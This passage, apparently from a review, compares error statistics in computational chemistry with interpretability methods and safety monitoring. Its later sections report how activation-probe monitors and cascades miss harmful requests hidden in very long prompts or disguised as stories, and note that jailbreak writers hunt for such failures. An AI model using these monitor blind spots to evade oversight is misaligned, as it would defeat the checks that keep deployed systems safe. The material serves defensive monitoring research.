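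Hansen, Mortensen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware electronic density-functional distributions*, explain why standard statistical fitting gives poor error bars for functionals. Such fitting assumes that the right functional is among the candidates, so its uncertainty shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. But no simple functional is exact, and the real errors don't shrink. BEEF's designers compensate by scaling the uncertainties back up. Hansen and colleagues instead fit a distribution over mixtures of five simple functionals so that the spread of its predictions matches the actual errors.

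They tested this on 222 atomisation energies, and the predicted uncertainties for PBE were about the right size. Most of PBE's error was a bias towards binding atoms too strongly. Using the average of the fitted distribution instead of PBE removed that bias and halved the root-mean-square error, from 0.179 to 0.090 eV per atom (4.1 to 2.1 kcal/mol). A table of absolute errors would not have shown that so much of the error was correctable.

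In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to fast machine-learning models that imitate five functionals. They calibrated the spread on experimental data for simple molecules and solids, then tested it on the density and structure of 21 liquids. The spread was still a useful guide to how far the predictions could be trusted. Before calibrating, they removed some outliers, including solid noble gases, which the models wrongly predict would fall apart, so the error bars don't cover failures of that kind.

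Conformal prediction uses the errors on held-out cases to set the width of an interval, with a formal guarantee that a chosen share of new cases will fall inside. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that chance alone decided which cases went into which group. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) reports that adjusting the intervals to each atom's surroundings made their coverage more even for surroundings represented in the training data, but not for those left out, where this condition fails.

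### How far chemists have adopted these statistics

Pernot wrote in 2022 that most users still relied on the mean absolute error, and it remains the usual measure. The normalized error ratio that Liang and Head-Gordon use to rank functionals is calculated entirely from mean absolute errors. One obstacle to using a better measure is sample size. GSCDB137's sets have 61 entries on average, so $Q_{95}$ for a typical set would depend on its three or four worst cases.

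Some chemists report more than the average error. *Benchmarking Basis Sets for Density Functional Theory Thermochemistry Calculations* (2024) gives the median, the 95th percentile and the share of errors above 20 kJ/mol beside each mean. The means were typically two to three times the medians. If the errors had followed a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio would have been about 1.2. Most errors were therefore well below the mean, which a few much larger errors had raised.

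Machine-learning models of atoms and molecules are in a similar position. According to *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), many ways to estimate uncertainty already exist. But there is no established practice of publishing estimates with every model and checking that they are right.

### Two methods with the same average in a neural network

The problem carries over to interpretability. Suppose a researcher picks 100 components at random from a large network, measures each one's effect exactly by activation patching, and compares the results with estimates from two faster methods.

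| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on 95 of the components | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Error on the other five | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $Q_{95}$ | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Share of errors within 0.1 | 100% | 95% |

The two methods have the same average error, but method B looks five times better by $Q_{95}$. $Q_{95}$ ignores the size of the worst 5% of errors, and B's five large errors make up exactly 5%. A sixth large error would raise its $Q_{95}$ from 0.01 to 0.81. The bootstrap would show this sensitivity, because about 38% of the redrawn samples would contain six or more large errors, and the confidence interval for $Q_{95}$ would therefore stretch from 0.01 to 0.81. Researchers can also apply the bootstrap to whole circuits.

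The harm depends on which five components method B gets wrong. Suppose each has a true effect of 0.85 on whether a model refuses harmful requests, but method B estimates it as 0.04. A researcher who investigates every component with an estimated effect above 0.1 would miss all five. With method A, the estimates would be 0.80 or 0.90, so the researcher would find them all. Real errors can cluster like this because attribution patching tends to underestimate the effects of saturated attention heads.

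The sign of the error also matters. If method B had put the five components at 1.66 instead of 0.04, its absolute errors would be the same, but the researcher would have found all five and could have corrected their estimates with a few exact measurements. In a search for components that could cause harm, an underestimate is more dangerous because the researcher could miss one, while an overestimate only wastes time. An overestimate is more dangerous when the claim is that a safeguard inside the model has a strong effect. Pernot and Savin mention the alternative of reporting the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the signed errors, which distinguishes underestimates from overestimates in a way that a single percentile of absolute errors can't.

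A 5% risk may be acceptable to a chemist who will test the compound in a laboratory anyway. But if a monitor checks a million conversations a day, its error would exceed $Q_{95}$ in 50,000 of them. People who write jailbreaks also search for inputs on which a monitor fails, so the monitor's failure rate on ordinary prompts would understate the risk. A researcher making a safety claim therefore needs to know how large the worst errors are, where they occur, and how rare they are.

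### Why test cases must resemble the cases of use

$C(\eta)$ and $Q_{95}$ apply to new cases only if those cases are like the ones in the test set. For example, B3LYP's error in the total atomisation energy grows with the size of the molecule. Pernot and Savin point out that for ordinary organic molecules of more than 40 atoms, the error will exceed the errors in their test set, so a $Q_{95}$ from that set would be useless for those molecules. They therefore divided the energies by the number of atoms, which removed most of the trend.

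A larger test set doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Weymuth and Reiher (2022), in *The Transferability Limits of Static Benchmarks*, examined the 4,986 entries of the older database MGCDB84. Removing the ten entries with the largest errors lowered the root-mean-square error by 17% for PBE and by 31% for the better functional B97M-rV. Squaring the errors makes this measure more sensitive to extremes than the mean absolute error.

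The largest error, 122 kcal/mol for PBE, was in the total energy of a single atom and amounted to only 0.04% of that energy. Few users need this quantity, so the largest errors in a mixed benchmark can be as irrelevant to them as the average error. Weymuth and Reiher recommend calculating reference values for the molecules a chemist is studying, and adding more as the chemist moves on to new molecules.

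Attribution patching was accurate in one robot-control model but not in another, so a researcher making a safety claim should measure the method's errors on the model the claim is about, with prompts like those the claim covers. Exact patching of a random sample can then bound how many large errors remain.

Researchers also need to break down the results by type of component. In the invented example, method B is accurate for 95 of the 100 components. If the other five are the only saturated attention heads in the sample, method B is wrong about every saturated head.

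## How much a circuit changes when the analysis is repeated

A circuit is a statistical estimate. The researcher measures each connection's effect on each prompt, averages the effects over a sample of prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest averages. Another sample would give slightly different averages, which can move connections near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

Suppose two connections have average effects of 0.52 and 0.50 over all possible prompts, and only one of them can be included in the circuit. Each effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of $0.25/\sqrt{100} = 0.025$. If the two effects vary independently, their difference has a standard error of about 0.035, and the weaker connection will have the higher measured average, and so be chosen, in about 29% of samples. To choose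 the stronger one 95% of the time, the researcher needs about 850 prompts. If the standard deviation were 0.75, the researcher would need about 7,600.

Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The index falls quickly as circuits diverge, so two circuits of 20 connections that share 16 have an index of only 16/24, or 0.67.

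### Redrawing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured this instability on the Mary and John task, a verb task (choosing a verb that agrees with its subject) and a year task (completing a span of years with a later year). They used GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, one of them trained to follow instructions. For each model and task, they resampled the dataset 100 times with the bootstrap and ran EAP-IG on each sample.

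Méloux and colleagues also calculated exact effects prompt by prompt, though only for two tasks in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was typically about half its mean. For attribution patching's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The researchers blame noise from the approximation for this greater relative variation. But the estimates generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, and their means were smaller by an even larger factor, so underestimation is probably part of the explanation.

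The table gives the average Jaccard index for some of the combinations, with the circuit error in brackets. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the whole network's.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | Newly generated prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| Llama, Mary and John | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
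| Llama, years | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Llama, verbs | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) | – |
| GPT-2, verbs | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) | – |
| Average over all combinations tested | 0.56 (44%) | 0.79 (30%) | 0.80 (15%) |

GPT-2's perfect score on verbs means little, because at the default settings that circuit has only one connection. The averages in the last row cover different sets of tasks, since Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb prompts. On the five combinations they did paraphrase, the bootstrap average is only 0.43.

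It is doubtful that the underlying mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise, as they suggest. Resampling a dataset should shift its averages about as much as generating a new one of the same size, yet the new datasets gave much more stable circuits. For Llama on the Mary and John task, the circuit error also fell from 66% to 15%. The original and generated datasets probably differed in size or content.

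### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the settings. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, they tried seven combinations and compared each result with the median circuit of the seven, which has 28 connections and an error of 0.19. They got that circuit by summing each connection's scores over the prompts and using average activations as replacements. Taking replacements from the corrupted prompt instead gave 16 connections, all in the median circuit, for an index of 16/28, or 0.57. When they also used the median of the scores instead of the sum, they got 10 connections, only three of which are in the median circuit. The index fell to 3/35, or 0.086, while the error was 0.20.

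All five circuits that used replacements from the corrupted prompt have an error of 0.20 and the same KL divergence to two figures, although they range from 10 to 23 connections. Circuits this small may hardly affect the output, so the scores may mostly reflect the corrupted activations in the rest of the network. If so, two nearly disjoint circuits with almost the same error aren't necessarily equally good explanations. MIB's faithfulness formula would help to check how much the circuits contribute, because it subtracts the score of an empty circuit.

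*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven analysis choices at once for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, and only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. About a third have 10 connections and over a quarter have 10,000, and the index between a circuit of 10 and one of 10,000 can't exceed 0.001.

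Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how widely the circuit spreads. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time, or 27% if their circuits were the same size. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. Using the same sample of prompts for both analyses left the 73% almost unchanged, while using the same metric to evaluate circuits lowered it to 59%. A bootstrap over prompts would therefore have missed nearly all of this variation.

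### Whether different circuits do different things

Circuits that share few connections may still do the same job, especially in a network with backup components. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using rarer words for some circuits and more common words for others.

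The circuits differed between rare and common words, but also between repeated runs with words of similar frequency. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most word groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits. Their tests can detect a difference, as they did in small networks trained to follow two separate rules.

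Mahale disputes that this explains the instability in GPT-2, because the circuits there were right on different prompts. Their agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between two names, so they can't be equivalent ways of doing the task. The larger ones were right up to 95% of the time and still failed on different prompts, which is better evidence for Mahale's view. The two studies also differ in that Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while most of Mahale's variation came from the method.

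For some purposes the exact connections matter little. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In a test with only two samples of examples, the circuits for sycophancy had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, but the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.97) and reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount. Each vector averages over many features, so swapping a few connections hardly changes it.

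### Different wordings, different circuits

Wu and colleagues examined resampling and rewording separately. They worked with one template (a fixed sentence pattern with slots for names or nouns) at a time. They drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts and compared the resulting circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, so a better scoring rule can remove some of the instability.

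These overlaps aren't comparable with those of Méloux and colleagues, who resampled with replacement and didn't separate the templates. Many of Méloux's runs also produced circuits with a few dozen connections or fewer, whereas Wu's circuits had hundreds or thousands.

Wu and colleagues then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from mixed templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. In one test, Wu and colleagues ran the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular verb next. The whole network gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong form, but with the circuit from the senators prompt, it gave the wrong form 0.22 more.

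Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That goes beyond the evidence, since many templates could share a few circuits, as the templates did here. Still, a researcher who has tested one phrasing of a harmful request can't assume that the same circuit handles the others. Training a model with most of its weights set to zero didn't solve the problem. On one coding task, circuits from different templates had an average index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary one.

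Faithfulness also varies widely between prompts, but Wu and colleagues consider most of this harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_N}\right|,$$

where $Q_N$ is the change in the network's output measure from the corrupted to the clean prompt, and $Q_C$ is the same change for the circuit. Suppose $Q_N$ is 0.80 and $Q_C$ is 0.60 on one prompt, which gives $U = 0.25$. On another prompt, $Q_N$ is 0.01 and $Q_C$ is −0.19. The gap is again 0.20, but $U$ is 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from prompts like the second, where the network's own change was close to zero.

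They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. For these two prompts, that gives $U = |1 - 0.41/0.81| = 0.49$, while averaging the separate scores gives about 10. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in the sum. If $Q_C$ on the second prompt were 0.21, the circuit would get a perfect score despite missing by 0.20 on both prompts.

### What more computing would remove

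*From Prescriptive to Predictive* (2021), a paper on computational chemistry, distinguishes uncertainty that better data can reduce from real variability, such as differences in a chemical's toxicity between people. Circuits have both, and exact patching and more prompts reduce only the uncertainty. If a connection matters on some prompts and not others, that variation is a property of the network, and more computation won't remove it.

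A network might use connection A for half of its prompts and connection B for the other half. If each connection has an effect of 1 when the network uses it and 0 otherwise, both effects have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of each average is only 0.005, so a circuit with both connections will appear in nearly every resample, even though the network never uses both on the same prompt. Sorting the prompts by template might reveal the two mechanisms.

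Méloux and colleagues recommend measuring the two kinds of variation separately. They computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small, so nobody yet knows how much of the instability in Llama would disappear with exact patching.

### A guarantee against small changes to the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for individual connections. The method deletes each prompt with probability $p$, finds a circuit from the prompts that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection that appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs and rules out one that is absent from more than a fraction $\tau$ of them. The remaining connections are undecided, and the method leaves them out of the circuit too.

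The guarantee rests on a short argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ of the prompts. In a share $p^r$ of the runs, the method deletes all the changed prompts anyway, so those runs give the same circuit as before. Even if every other run now omits a connection that it used to include, the connection's share falls by at most $1 - p^r$. A connection that started above $\tau$ therefore keeps its majority as long as

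$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

For the Mary and John task, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts with $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$. After nine changes, a share of 0.90 would still be at least 0.53, but ten changes could lower it to just below half. The guarantee therefore covers up to nine changes, and it holds with 99.9% confidence because the number of runs is finite.

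The theorem states that the decision about each connection stays the same, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. A connection whose share fell from 0.91 to 0.60 would still have a majority, yet the method would leave it out. Rerunning the method on the changed data could therefore give a different circuit.

Nine changes is also a small number compared with the roughly 37 prompts that a bootstrap sample of 100 leaves out. Guarantees against as many as 59 changes required a deletion rate of 99%, which leaves each run with one prompt on average, so the votes come from circuits that are noisier than the averages researchers normally use. For image classifiers with 50 images per class, most of the results cover a single change. The guarantee covers only changes to the data, not to the replacement value or scoring rule.

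The method needs little extra computing time if the researcher stores each example's scores and repeats only the averaging and the cut-off. For one image network, a single circuit took 1 second, 1,000 full runs took 1,007 seconds, and the version with stored scores took 2.4 seconds. The same shortcut works for a bootstrap of any circuit built from averaged scores, so computing time needn't stop researchers from reporting stability. On three language tasks, the certified circuits also matched the accuracy of EAP-IG's circuits with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

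### A minimum overlap of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share 89% of their connections. Their own bootstrap results cover eight combinations of model and task, and only GPT-2's one-connection circuit passes.

The same threshold is much easier to reach for large circuits. Two random circuits of $k$ connections, drawn from a network with $N$, have an expected index of about $k/(2N - k)$. In GPT-2 small that is 0.003 for circuits of 200 connections, but 0.82 for circuits containing 90% of the network, so random circuits of that size would pass. The average can also be high when the resamples produce two different circuits. If half gave one circuit and half gave another, and the two had an index of 0.6, the average would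 be about 0.8. Méloux and colleagues found several peaks in some of GPT-2's results. The index also gives trivial and crucial connections equal weight, so a circuit could fail the test even though its most important connections never change.

How often each connection appears is more informative. *CIRCUS* (2026) reports these frequencies over a range of settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise, though the results apply only to the settings tried. Méloux and colleagues published similar counts from 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80%. The circuits differed, but together they excluded more than 98% of the network's connections.

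### Stable but wrong

Stability scores should be reported with faithfulness scores. Wu and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect overlap by returning the same circuit for every task. Llama's circuits for verbs come close to this problem. On newly generated prompts, they had an average index of 0.80 but disagreed with the whole network on 77% of prompts.

Errors in the effects themselves are harder to notice. Attribution patching, for example, underestimates the effects of saturated attention heads. If a head is saturated on every prompt, all 100 bootstrap circuits may wrongly leave it out, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

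Most methods in quantum chemistry are deterministic, so chemists learn even less from repetition. Repeating a density functional calculation reveals only tiny numerical errors, which Pernot and Savin assume to be under control when they compare methods. Pernot calls the predominance of systematic errors a major obstacle to estimating uncertainty in the field. Simm, Proppe and Reiher (2017), in *Error Assessment of Computational Models in Chemistry*, discuss how to remove systematic errors. Removing them requires reference values.

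Diffusion Monte Carlo is an exception because it samples at random, so its results vary between runs. More sampling narrows the statistical error bar but doesn't reduce the fixed-node error. Bootstrapping a circuit has the same limitation. It measures the effect of the choice of prompts, but every resample uses the same scoring rule and replacement value, so it doesn't measure the effect of those choices.

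## Using expensive calculations to check and correct cheap ones

Researchers can use a few well-chosen calculations that take a lot of compute to make thousands of less demanding ones more accurate, or to find out which of those to distrust. Chemists have several ways of doing this, and interpretability researchers have recently begun to use similar ones.

### Adding a correction from a smaller calculation

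CCSD(T) with a large set of orbitals is often too slow to run. For a given molecule, its computing time grows with about the fourth power of the number of orbitals, so a set four times as large takes roughly 256 times as long. Composite methods avoid that calculation. The chemist runs a faster method with the large set and adds the difference between the two methods in a small set:

$$E_{\text{high}}^{\text{large}} \approx E_{\text{low}}^{\text{large}} + \left(E_{\text{high}}^{\text{small}} - E_{\text{low}}^{\text{small}}\right).$$

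Suppose the faster method is MP2 and the chemist wants the interaction energy of two stacked molecules. The numbers here are invented, in kcal/mol.

| | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
| MP2 | −4.2 | −4.9 |
| CCSD(T) | −2.1 | too slow to run |

The correction is −2.1 − (−4.2) = 2.1, and the composite result is −4.9 + 2.1 = −2.8. If CCSD(T) with the large set would have given −2.75, the composite result is off by 0.05, compared with 2.15 for MP2 with the large set and 0.65 for CCSD(T) with the small set.

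The error of a composite result equals the change in the gap between the two methods from the small basis set to the large one. Here the gap goes from 2.1 to 2.15, an error of 0.05, although both energies change by about 0.7. A small basis set causes similar errors in both methods, so most of the error cancels.

The best-known composite methods are the Gaussian-*n* series from Pople's group. In *Machine learning for accuracy in density functional approximations*, Voss (2023) puts their errors at about 1 kcal/mol against measured heats of formation and a few similar properties. The W4-17 atomisation energies in GSCDB137 come from a more demanding composite method, Weizmann-4. Good results on one property don't always carry over to another. Errors in CBS-QB3, also a composite method, distorted an earlier ranking of functionals for barriers.

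### Learning the difference

A composite method still needs an expensive calculation for every molecule. Delta-learning needs them only for a training set. The chemist runs both methods on the training molecules, fits a model $f$ to the differences, and then estimates the energy of a new molecule $x$ as

$$E_{\text{high}}(x) \approx E_{\text{low}}(x) + f(x).$$

Suppose the energies in a dataset have a standard deviation of 100 kcal/mol, and a fast method's errors have a standard deviation of 5 kcal/mol. A model that removes 90% of the spread in its target would leave an error of about 10 kcal/mol if trained on the energies, and 0.5 kcal/mol if trained on the fast method's errors. In practice, those errors may be harder to fit, because a good fast method already accounts for the regular part of the energies.

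Voss notes that such corrections leave the electron density from the faster calculation unchanged. A model that corrects only the energy therefore doesn't help a chemist who needs a dipole moment, which is calculated from the density.

### The same correction in a neural network

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* applies this idea to attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching. The method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of components exactly and finds the median error in their gradient-based estimates. It then shifts every unmeasured estimate by that median and uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

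The table shows the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons. Errors are scaled so that 1.00 is the error left when the researcher uses all 256 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates uncorrected.

| Task | Largest estimates only | Largest estimates, with their median error as the correction | Guided-AP |
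|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Completing facts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The middle column shows that exact checks of only the top candidates are poor evidence about the accuracy of the rest. Neurons with the largest estimates also have unusual errors, and shifting the estimates for thousands of ordinary neurons by the same amount nearly doubles the total error on two tasks.

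Guided-AP can also correct a component's average effect over many prompts. Let $g_p$ be the gradient estimate on prompt $p$, $\Delta_p$ the exact effect, and $\bar{g}$ the average estimate over all the prompts of interest. With exact measurements on $n$ other prompts, the corrected average is

$$\bar{g} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(\Delta_p - g_p\right).$$

Gradient estimates take little compute, so $\bar{g}$ can cover thousands of prompts. Almost all of the standard error then comes from the second term, and it is roughly the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for the exact effects and 0.05 for the differences, 25 exact measurements give a standard error of about 0.01. Averaging the exact effects directly would take 625 measurements to reach the same standard error.

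On a fact-completion task, this correction cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Averaging the same measurements directly gave 5.8 to 14.9 times more error. Some of that gap probably arose because the researchers patched each component mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, which would make a direct average too high. This choice of prompts may also explain why the correction raised the error by 52% on the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5-7B, a failure the paper attributes to selection bias.

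### When the difference is no simpler than the quantity

All these corrections assume that the difference between the cheap and expensive results varies less than the expensive result. A researcher can test this on a small sample. If $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of results, the best straight-line correction leaves errors with a standard deviation $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times that of the expensive results.

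Comparisons of attribution patching with exact patching have found correlations from near zero to near one. In the robot-control model GR00T N1.7, the correlation was 0.946, so a correction would leave 32% of the spread. In the network that completes Python documentation, $r^2$ was 0.27, so 85% would remain. In the other robot-control model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation was 0.089 and more than 99% would remain. The gradient estimates are nearly useless in that case, and a researcher would do better to use all the available compute for exact patching.

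Adding a learned correction to an estimate without rescaling the estimate can be worse than ignoring the estimate. In the Python network, the estimates were typically about double the exact scores. If they also varied twice as widely, the differences between the estimates and the exact scores would vary 1.7 times as widely as the exact scores, and would probably be harder to learn.

A correction that comes from theory can also fail. *When Attribution Patching Lies* adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which reduced the error in most of the paper's models and tasks. But on the Mary and John task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the five most important components from 22% to 47%, because the patch moved the activations so far that the omitted terms were larger than the added one. Dividing the move into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. Chemists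 have a similar problem with MP2, whose energies become extremely inaccurate as the energy gap between filled and empty orbitals closes. In such molecules, the difference between MP2 and CCSD(T) may be too erratic for a small set of orbitals to capture.

### Warning signs

Chemists also use diagnostics, which are numbers that warn when a method may be outside its safe range. Timothy Lee and Peter Taylor proposed the most familiar one, T1, in 1989. Coupled cluster theory starts from one placement of the electrons and mixes in others, and T1 measures the total weight of the moves that shift a single electron:

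$$T_1 = \frac{\lVert t_1 \rVert}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $t_1$ is the list of those weights and $N$ is the number of electrons in the correlation calculation. A large T1 value suggests that the starting placement was poor. The usual limit is 0.02, though chemists often accept higher values for transition metals. T1 needs no extra computing, because a CCSD calculation produces the weights anyway. But it doesn't estimate the error, and a low value doesn't guarantee that the starting placement was good, because the weights of single moves can be small in molecules that need two placements differing by a pair of electrons.

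The closest equivalent for attribution patching is the reliability score in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, which compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta\right|}{\left|\delta^{\top}\nabla M\right|}.$$

For the S-shaped curve used earlier, the second-order term is 0.044 and the estimate is 0.015, so $\tilde{R}$ is about 3, far above the suggested limit of 0.3. This correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, but adding the second-order term corrects little of the error, so a flagged component may need exact patching.

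In Pythia-410M, the limit of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. For 1,000 components, that means 144 bad estimates among the 400 flagged and 18 among the other 600. Patching only the flagged components exactly would save 60% of the work of patching them all, and would leave about 3% of the remaining estimates off by more than half.

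The paper also reports that correcting only the flagged components of GPT-2 gives 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. That saving is doubtful because the score used to flag components contains the same second-order term as the correction, so calculating the score for every component already produces all the corrections.

### Screening every component and checking some at random

With about 30,000 components and 1,000 pairs of prompts, patching every component on every pair takes 30 million runs. Screening the components with gradients and then using exact patching on only the top 300 takes about 1% as many.

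Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who developed AtP\*, point out that exact checks on shortlisted components catch only overestimates. A component with a large effect but a low estimate never reaches the shortlist, so nobody checks it.

Their bound on missed effects comes from a separate test. It patches a random subset of components all at once, then repeats this many times with new subsets. The estimated effect of component $n$ is

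$$\hat{I}(n) = \left(\text{average effect of subsets with } n\right) - \left(\text{average effect of subsets without } n\right).$$

If the components' effects simply add up, the other components contribute about equally to both averages, and the difference between the averages is the effect of $n$. The scatter in the results then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the shortlist. Every run gives information about all the components, so this method takes far less compute than patching them one by one.

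The effect of patching several components together isn't always the sum of their individual effects. In the earlier example with two backup components, if each subset includes a component with probability 0.1, the test estimates an effect of −0.1 for each of the two. That is much smaller than their joint effect of −1, but patching each one alone would have given zero.

A simpler check is to patch 300 of the unlisted components at random and count how many have an effect above some cut-off chosen beforehand. Suppose none do. If a fraction $q$ of the unlisted components were misses, the chance of finding none in 300 would be $(1-q)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

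$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the 30,000 components could still be misses. That is 300 components, as many as are on the shortlist. A single miss in the sample would raise this upper limit to about 470. To lower it to 10, the researcher would have to check about 7,800 components and find no misses, and patching all 30,000 would be only about four times as much work.

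The test for AtP\* bounds the size of any missed effect, and the random check bounds the number of misses. A safety claim may need both, because one large miss could matter as much as 300 small ones. The random check's 300 measurements are also a representative sample, so their median error can be used to correct the estimates for all the unpatched components.

### Cheap probes backed by a language model

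Developers can check a deployed model's conversations for harm by having a second language model read them, but doing that for every conversation could double their computing costs. A probe on the first model's activations adds almost nothing to those costs, because the model already computes the activations. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 very small classifiers at once on Gemma-2-9B's activations, and the model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. The classifiers averaged 80% accuracy over 24 tasks, which is too low for a monitor that acts alone.

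A cascade combines the probe and the language model. The developer sets a lower and an upper threshold for the probe's score, accepts the probe's classification when the score falls outside this range, and sends all other inputs to the language model.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used this approach to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe alone caught 43% of these conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. A cascade that sent the 40% of cases the probe was least certain about to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did as well as running that model on every case. In general, cascades matched a language model's accuracy with a third to a half of the compute, though none beat the strongest model.

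They defined the least certain cases as those with scores closest to the median. That suits their test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, nearly all conversations are harmless, including those near the median, so the developer would need a different rule.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes of this kind. A cascade that combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, calling Flash for about 8% of prompts, had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap. The table gives results for the separate parts. The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

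| Classifier | Overall error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 6.2% | 99% | 48% |
| Standard attention probe | 3.5% | 88% | 43% |
| Improved attention probe | 2.6% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6% | 21% |

All three probes learned from short prompts. The first two average over the whole prompt, and a short harmful request in a long prompt hardly changes that average, so they miss it. The improved probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens (pieces of text, often a word or less), so the rest of a long prompt doesn't lower its score.

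A cascade can't repair such misses if the probe gives the attack a confidently low score, because the attack is never sent to the language model. Similarly, components that attribution patching scores near zero don't get exact checks. The remedy for both is to check a random sample of what was skipped, which for the probe means sending some of the confidently harmless cases to the language model. If a sample of 300 turns out clean, up to 1% of the rest could still be harmful, or 10,000 in every million. That bound also assumes the language model is right, and Flash missed one in five disguised attacks.

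The probe's uncertainty may not be the best reason to call the language model, because the model can be just as uncertain, or wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) trains a second probe to predict how much the call would improve the result. On four safety datasets, choosing cases by this prediction beat choosing them by uncertainty over much of the range of budgets. The method also found cases worth sending to the language model in groups where the model was less accurate than the first probe on average.

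### Learned substitutes for density functionals

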